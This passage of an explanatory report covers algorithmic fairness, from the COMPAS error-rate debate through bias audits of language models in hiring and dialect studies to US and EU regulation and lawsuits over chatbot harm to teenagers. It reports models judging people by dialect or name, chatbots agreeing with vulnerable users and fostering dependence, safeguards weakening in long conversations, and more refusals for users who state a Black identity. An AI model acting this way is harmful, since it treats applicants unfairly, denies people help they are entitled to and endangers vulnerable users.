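| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
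| New arrest, among those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica answered that a test can work well for judges, Northpointe's customers, and still look very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies.

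Chouldechova connected the two findings by showing that, with base rates of 51% and 39%, a program whose ratings are equally accurate for both groups must have at least one kind of error rate that differs between them. She also found a large imbalance with a higher cutoff for "higher risk," which some critics had said ProPublica set too low.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changed the predictive values but barely changed the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only from people who reoffended or only from people who didn't. The gap in error rates that ProPublica criticized therefore remained.

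### What the impossibility result leaves open

The result doesn't show that the whole gap in COMPAS was unavoidable. If the predictive values and miss rates had been the same for both groups, the base rates in ProPublica's data would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, and the miss rates also differed widely.

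A better program can still make fewer mistakes about everyone. In the bank example, suppose the miss rate falls to 5% and the predictive value rises to 95%. The false positive rates then fall from 20% and 5% to 5% and about 1%. They are still unequal, but far fewer reliable people in either group lose a loan. COMPAS had plenty of room for improvement, since 39% of the people it rated higher risk had no new arrest.

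The mathematics also takes the base rates as given. ProPublica counted arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will catch more offenders there, and the base rate will partly reflect where police patrol. A program can predict these arrests equally well for both groups and still carry the unfairness of the policing into bail decisions.

The most important measure depends on what happens to people after they are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum sentence and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the false positive rates are 20% in group A and 5% in the other group, and the sentences are three years and one year, people in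 group A who would not reoffend would spend an average of 0.3 years, or almost four months, longer in prison. If a high score instead gets someone a place in a drug treatment programme, failing to flag a person who would reoffend can do more harm than wrongly flagging one who would not.

### Testing language models

A language model often makes no single decision that testers can score. The same model may draft a reference and suggest careers to a school leaver, and neither task has a known right answer. Testers therefore can't calculate error rates or predictive values, so they mostly check whether the model's answers change when only a person's group changes.

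In a paired-prompt test, testers send a model the same request twice, changing one detail, such as a name. Models can answer identical requests differently, so testers use thousands of pairs and measure the average difference. Careful testers also repeat some requests unchanged to see how much the answers vary by chance.

Stereotype benchmarks are ready-made sets of prompts. One called BBQ describes two people from different groups without revealing which of them did something, and asks who did it. A model scores badly if it picks the person who fits the stereotype instead of answering that it can't tell. Another, BOLD, has 23,679 sentence openings on subjects such as gender, race and religion. The model continues them, and testers compare the tone of the results.

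Simulated hiring is a paired-prompt test with an allocative outcome. Testers show the model the same CV under different names and ask whether to invite the applicant or how much to pay. The method comes from field experiments on human employers. In one with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

### The dialect study

Models can also infer a person's group from indirect cues. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by dialect alone, using prompts that didn't mention race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began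 "I am so happy". They placed each tweet in a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They got similar results with tweets that weren't paired in this way.

The researchers tested 12 models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive top associations, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". When given only text in African American English, its top associations included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. In murder cases, they chose the death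 penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the time for speakers of standard English.

These percentages don't predict real verdicts, because no court decides a case on one tweet. Hofmann and colleagues' more lasting finding comes from comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the associations with African Americans as a named group improved from −0.22 to 1.05, but the associations with the dialect stayed at about −1. Human raters would have noticed open racism and marked it down, but they may not have thought to check for prejudice against a dialect.

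Those models are now several generations old. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in two newer open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. They collected more than 24,000 responses to prompts from BOLD. In some prompts, users said they were Black, Singaporean or white. In others, they wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. Users who said they were Black got more refusals. Users who wrote in either dialect got almost no refusals, but they got more negative answers on some sensitive topics, especially politics and religion.

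This doesn't show whether Hofmann and colleagues' result still holds, because the models were answering the speaker rather than judging the speaker's character. The two researchers also wrote the dialect prompts themselves with help from a language model, and real speakers may write differently. But both studies found that a model can respond differently to a group's name than to the group's speech, so a benchmark that only names groups will miss part of the problem.

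### Simulated hiring with newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. For each advertisement, the study created four pairs of applicants with the same education and work history, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting each applicant to a phone screen. This gave 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for gender.

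Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by 24,024 gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The table shows five of the models. A plus sign means the model favoured white-named applicants or men.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
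|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-named applicants. Nine favoured Black-named applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. The OpenAI results fit that explanation, but the study didn't examine how any model was trained, and it included only one model from before 2024. Many of the newer models it tested are small, cheap versions, and it didn't include the GPT-6 models.

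The average gap also hides many cases where the name changed the model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B had a race gap of only 3 points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. It accepted only the Black-named applicant in roughly 2,180 of those pairs and only the white-named one in roughly 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. That does not help the applicants who were rejected because of their names.

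Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar problem in nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism shifted slightly, mostly in extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

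Asking a different question can also reverse the finding on gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. They made 12 versions of each CV, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, and had each model play both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

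The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name. The researchers gave men words like "decisive" and women words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, they separated the effect of these words from that of the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested, while a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

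A model that assigns higher pay for "decisive" than for "empathetic" applies the same rule to everyone, but if women more often describe themselves as empathetic, they will get less than men with the same work history. Whether this counts as gender bias is debatable, and an audit that changes only names would miss it.

### Bias as political slant

Politicians often use "bias" in another sense, to mean that a model favours one political side. The White House used it this way in the AI Action Plan when it called for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of ideological bias. A model can be biased in one sense but not the other, for example by writing equally good speeches for both parties while ranking women's CVs lower than men's.

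The simplest test of political bias is to give the model a political questionnaire and place its answers on a left-right scale. But people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and a model that picks a side when forced to may present both sides in an ordinary conversation.

Paired prompts are closer to normal use. A tester might ask for one essay for stricter gun laws and one against them, then compare the quality of the arguments, the number of caveats and whether the model refused either request. The grader is often another language model, which may have its own slant. Testers can also show the answers to voters from different parties and ask which way the answers lean. This measures how slanted the answers seem, though voters with strong views may see a balanced answer as biased against their side.

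All these tests need a definition of neutral. Equal treatment is a sensible definition for gun laws, where people disagree partly about values. It works badly when the evidence clearly favours one side. If a tester asks a model to argue that vaccines cause autism and then that they don't, an accurate model should add more caveats to the first essay, and a simple comparison would count this as slant. The choice of topics therefore affects the score, much as the choice of baseline affects a measure of discrimination.

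### What the measurements miss

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. None of the three fairness measures checks this. A coin toss would refuse the same share of every group, with the same error rates, but would be a terrible way to choose employees. A program can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Raman and colleagues give the example of medical models that rely on past healthcare costs and can underdiagnose disease as a result. Someone who couldn't get treatment has low costs however ill they are.

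Raman and colleagues object more generally to measuring only the model. A recruiter may ignore the model's rankings, or may follow them for men and question them for women. Over time, many small disadvantages can add up to a difference in health or wealth that no test of a single system would detect. For general-purpose models, they don't prescribe a fixed result, such as an 80% ratio, because what is fair depends on the use. They want developers to study how their design choices affect fairness and to disclose whom they supply, and they want deployers to test their own systems.

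This is a good reason to measure fairness later in the process, but not to stop measuring it. An employer can calculate the four-fifths ratio from the people it actually hires, so the result reflects the program, the recruiter and every step between them, but outsiders usually can't do this. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and that effects after deployment were among the main gaps.

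Benchmark results may be a poor guide to bias in real decisions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in advice on salary negotiation. In another 2025 study, by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details to a hiring task. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simulated hiring is more realistic than a benchmark, but a one-word answer about an invented applicant is still far from how a company hires. An employer would learn more by running paired CVs through its own system, with its own job advertisements and instructions. Public benchmarks are still useful as a quick first check, since a model that fails an easy test needs attention before anyone builds on it.

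### When a correction treats people unequally

Some corrections create new unfairness. To give groups A and B equal false positive rates, the bank could set a higher bar for flagging people in group A. Two applicants with the same estimated risk would then get different answers because of their group. The US Federal Trade Commission made a broader version of this argument when it abandoned cases based on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission said that such cases effectively require companies to decide by race. The newer models that favour Black-named applicants show that the concern has some basis, and Gao and colleagues say that a gap in either direction violates the requirement of equal treatment.

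Many ways of correcting unfairness don't take anyone's group membership into account, so they don't require quotas or separate cut-offs. If a hiring program marks people down for a career break that has no bearing on the job, the employer can remove that criterion for everyone, which helps fathers who stayed at home as well as mothers. A developer can also collect better data on people the program often gets wrong, or stop it from rewarding words like "decisive".

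Ignoring group membership can be unfair too. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating did. A judge who treated the rating the same way for both sexes would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, meant to make scores indicate the same risk for both sexes, but Broward County didn't use it.

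## Who has the duty to prevent discrimination

With COMPAS, one company made the program and Broward County used it. Hiring software can divide responsibility among more organisations. Suppose a hotel chain chooses receptionists with a CV-ranking program bought from a software vendor, which built it on a large AI developer's language model. Each of these three organisations can check something that the other two can't.

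| Organisation | What it can check | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Whether the model's answers change with the name or dialect on a CV | The jobs, instructions and cut-offs that customers will use |
| Software vendor | Whether the finished program ranks groups differently, and which criteria cause this | The data behind the model, and how recruiters use the rankings |
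| Hotel chain | Whom it interviews and hires, and whether the criteria matter for the job | How the program and the model work |

A fault can go undetected even if the vendor, the developer and the hotel chain all run tests. If the vendor tests its program in June, the developer replaces the model in August, and the chain's next yearly check is in January, the new model could rank women lower for five months before anyone checks. Or the vendor might find no gap between men and women in pooled results from 200 employers, even though the program ranks women lower for this chain's night shifts.

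The developer also cannot solve the problem at the start. Raman and colleagues dispute the common idea that carefully selecting training data can guarantee fairness, because researchers know too little about how a developer's choices affect the products that others build.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns most duties to the provider of a high-risk system. The provider must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, examine the system's data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and document how the system works. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, and confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

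The hotel chain, as deployer, has to follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep the program's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough. It also has to tell applicants that it uses the program in decisions about them.

The developer has fewer duties. It must give the vendor documents on what the model can and can't do. Under the EU's code of practice, even the developers of the most capable models can decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

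These roles can change. If a manager at the hotel chain pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them, the chain probably becomes a provider, because it has turned a general product into a hiring system. Small firms may be especially likely to do this without knowing they have taken on a provider's duties.

A vendor can also argue that its product isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by date. Cooley, a law firm, explains that the vendor makes this judgement itself but still has to register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states refused. A CV-ranking program shouldn't qualify for the exemption, since it profiles people.

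Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then report the results to the regulator.

This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank nurses' CVs must do an assessment, but the hotel chain doesn't have to, even if both bought the same program. The exemption saves private employers some paperwork, but an applicant's risk of unfair treatment doesn't depend on who owns the employer. The assessment is also mostly a written plan, so a hospital can complete one without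 comparing the program's results for men and women.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which also banned undressing tools, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar systems. According to Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards were late, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied.

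A company can't easily certify a program before a standard exists, which is a good reason to delay the vendor's duties. It is a much weaker reason to delay the notice to applicants, which takes one sentence on a web form.

For some products, the delay may also last much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by the new deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that this exemption covers a whole product type, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same program to new customers. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid major changes, even ones that would make the program fairer. Hiring software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply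 by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until a system has to comply, European equality and data protection law still applies to employers, but applicants have to find the discrimination themselves.

The Omnibus made one kind of bias test easier. To check whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group, a tester must know or estimate people's ethnicity. EU law tightly restricts the use of such data, though sex and age aren't in the restricted category. The AI Act already had an exception for providers of high-risk systems. Orrick reports that the new rules extend it to AI models and other systems, so the hotel chain's supplier and the developer behind it could both use the exception.

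The tester must first consider using synthetic or less sensitive data, then hide people's identities, limit access and delete the data promptly. Lawmakers did not require anyone to run the tests, but they restored the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, which the Commission had proposed to loosen.

### New York's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* describes these as duties of employers and employment agencies. Vendors have no matching duty, although they usually know more about the tools.

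The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, calculating the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 50% and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although anyone who sued could use the published ratio as evidence. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and identified several reasons to distrust the results. For a tool that scores people, the auditor reports the share of each group above the median score, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit would show equal rates for men and women. But if the employer interviews only the top 100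 applicants, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

Missing data can also change the result. In another invented case, a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the women's selection rate is 90% of the men's. It also selects 20 of 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women, the women's rate would be only 73% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no violation of the rule, but that many tools could be in violation once missing data was taken into account.

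*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether an audit must examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor who looks only at the tool will miss any bias in how recruiters use it.

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audit reports and 13 had published notices. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

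These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law doesn't cover much tracking software and employers decide for themselves whether their tools count. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the result, which is that an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes no results is breaking the law. This discretion also makes the published results look better than they should. In their sample, 96% of the reported ratios were above 80%, but an employer with a bad result has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

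New York City did little to check whether companies complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

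Enforcement may improve because the agency now has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law, which never took effect. It would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in jobs, housing, health care and other important areas. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* lists the requirements employers would have faced, including a risk management programme, impact assessments and yearly reviews.

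The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice joined on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Four days later state lawmakers introduced a narrower replacement, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and instead requires employers to give notice before using an automated tool that materially influences a decision. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer must provide information about it within 30 days. Data Privacy + Security Insider's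 *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) adds that employers must keep records for at least three years and, in some circumstances, let people correct their data and ask for human review.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law but apply to fewer tools. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement (DLA Piper, 2026). If a recruiter at the hotel chain reads the program's rankings and then makes her own decision, Colorado's law probably applies but California's rules probably don't.

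### The federal retreat

Colorado's new law relies on older laws to prohibit discrimination, but the federal government is now doing less to enforce its own anti-discrimination laws. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes three federal changes in 2025. In January, the EEOC removed its guidance on how job discrimination law applies to AI hiring tools. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

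None of this changed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which still forbids employment practices that disadvantage people by race or sex without a good business reason. Applicants can still sue, but an agency can investigate a company on its own authority and demand data that no rejected applicant could get. Without agency investigations, enforcement depends mostly on private lawyers and the states.

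President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" addresses a different kind of bias. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a distorting ideology. The order doesn't apply to private employers or forbid companies from comparing results for men and women. It could still discourage some fairness work, because a developer that sells the same model to the government and to hiring firms may worry that the government will see a bias correction made for those firms as ideological.

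The administration has also pressured the states. It issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and sent Congress a proposal in March 2026. As of June 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI rules, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). Colorado lawmakers replaced their state's law just after the Justice Department had helped to block it, though GLACIS describes the change as the state's own decision, which is formally correct.

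Some states are moving the other way. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The hotel chain could not escape liability there by blaming the program.

### Can a vendor be liable?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main case testing whether the vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

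Federal job discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday compared itself to a company that teaches people to use Excel and is then blamed for their accounts. Before the hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked about a case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employer buying it doesn't know it does this. O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* reports that the question seemed to trouble her because, under Workday's reading of the law, it was unclear whether anyone would be liable.

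In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday could be an agent because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

Chang argues that a vendor that scores applicants can be an employer's agent, but not one that only stores their applications. An agent normally works under someone else's control. Employers can't see how a vendor's software scores people, but Chang argues that they keep enough control because they can switch off a feature, overrule a result or end the contract. By that reasoning, the developer of a general language model looks more like the company that stores applications, so a bias in the model might leave only the employer and the vendor that scores applicants liable.

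On 6 March 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). On 22 June she allowed claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that under California law a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. That would cover the vendor in her earlier question. In early July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

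All these rulings concern whether the case can go ahead. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim since the judge provisionally allowed it to proceed as a group action in May 2025.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says its customers choose which features to use, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

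Workday adds that people reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and from nearly 500 that didn't. This fairly answers anyone who treats a rejection as proof of bias, but most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere. A test for age discrimination would have to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the features.

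### Is existing discrimination law enough?

Opponents of new duties argue that biased hiring is already illegal whatever tool an employer uses, and that extra rules mainly create paperwork, which is hardest on small firms. *Mobley* gives them some support, because a judge has applied laws from the 1960s to modern software.

They also have a point about small firms. If an employer interviews 3 of 15 men and 2 of 15 women, the women's interview rate is 67% of the men's, well below four-fifths, but one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal. A yearly audit of such numbers costs money and reveals almost nothing. According to GLACIS, Colorado's lawmakers nevertheless removed the old law's exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff, so a small firm there may have lighter duties than planned but cannot claim that exemption.

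Supporters of new duties reply that people can't sue over a decision they can't see. Workday's latest filings support this. The company objects that most people in the group can't show that its software scored them, but applicants can't find out without records from Workday or the employer. Mobley had to infer that the software had scored him from how quickly the rejections came. Almost four years after he sued, the court still hasn't addressed whether the software treats people unfairly.

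New York's experience shows that a disclosure rule can also fail when nobody enforces it. Colorado's rule is better designed in one respect, because people get the information after a rejection, when they have a reason to use it, and the records could later serve as evidence. But ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so its effect depends largely on how many cases that office takes. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so nobody knows how much discrimination its duty of care would have prevented or how much it would have cost.

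Small firms' difficulty with testing is mostly a reason to give the testing to vendors, because a vendor with a million applications can detect a gap between groups that no 20-person employer could find. The employer would still have to tell applicants about the tool and check that its criteria suit the job, which even a small firm can do. The EU will require something close to this from December 2027. New York puts the audit duty on the employer, and Colorado has dropped its requirement for impact assessments.

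## Harm to users, privacy, creative work and the environment

Discrimination law was decades old when employers began using AI, but before 2025 lawmakers had written almost nothing about chatbots that harm their users. The first company policies mostly left out this harm too.

### Why existing rules missed chatbot harm

Usage policies, fairness tests and frontier safety frameworks can all miss the harm of users becoming dependent on chatbots. A boy who tells a chatbot that he feels alone breaks no usage policy, so the developer has no reason to close his account. A chatbot that made everyone equally dependent would pass a fairness test. Frontier safety frameworks leave this harm out because each resulting death is a separate event.

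Single messages are also hard to judge. "I missed you today" is harmless as a line in a story, but may be harmful if a lonely child reads something like it every night for six months.

Part of the cause is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. A chatbot's agreement does little damage in a conversation about films, but it is dangerous when the user believes that nobody would miss him. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards can weaken during long conversations, so the people who talk to a chatbot most may get the least protection.

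### The lawsuits

Character.AI let users invent characters and talk to them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). His mother sued that October. She argued that the app was a defective product, so she didn't have to show that anyone had misused it. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

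Other families followed, and Character.AI settled their cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* notes that the company denies their allegations. A year later, OpenAI was facing multiple lawsuits over young people's deaths or injuries, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

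### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

The best-known controlled study of this question is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109 people.

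People assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on it. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

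Only some of these results show cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, so it probably caused the differences between those groups. But the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether a person would have been better off without a chatbot. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues made that kind of comparison over periods of up to a week. They found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

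The same caution applies to any survey in which people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness than others. A single survey can't show whether loneliness led them to the chatbot, the chatbot displaced their friends, or a third cause, such as moving to a new school, led to both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

Studies of average effects can also miss the rare, severe cases behind the lawsuits. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a study of 981 people would have about a 1% chance of including even one such case, but a service with a billion users would harm 10,000. Companies therefore have good reason to guard against severe harm even if the average effect is small or positive.

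### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced new benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI wrote those standards itself, and a relative reduction doesn't show how many such responses remain.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people a week, according to *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, which adds that ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The 9% came from a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people ChatGPT failed.

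In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it switches on if users give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. It limits content on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, reminds users to take breaks, and notifies parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. The model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

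The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered an alert. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13.

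OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect its safeguards, because linking a parent's account can take several hours and most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were active. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert (凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters). Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up the link during a crisis could get no warning that evening. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, so it has no obvious reason to judge them harshly.

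OpenAI published figures on teenage use the same day. Teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. After a break reminder, nearly half paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as evidence that the reminders work, but many conversations would have ended in those five minutes anyway. To show that the reminders had an effect, the company would need to compare these conversations with similar ones that had no reminder.

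### The promised community safety report

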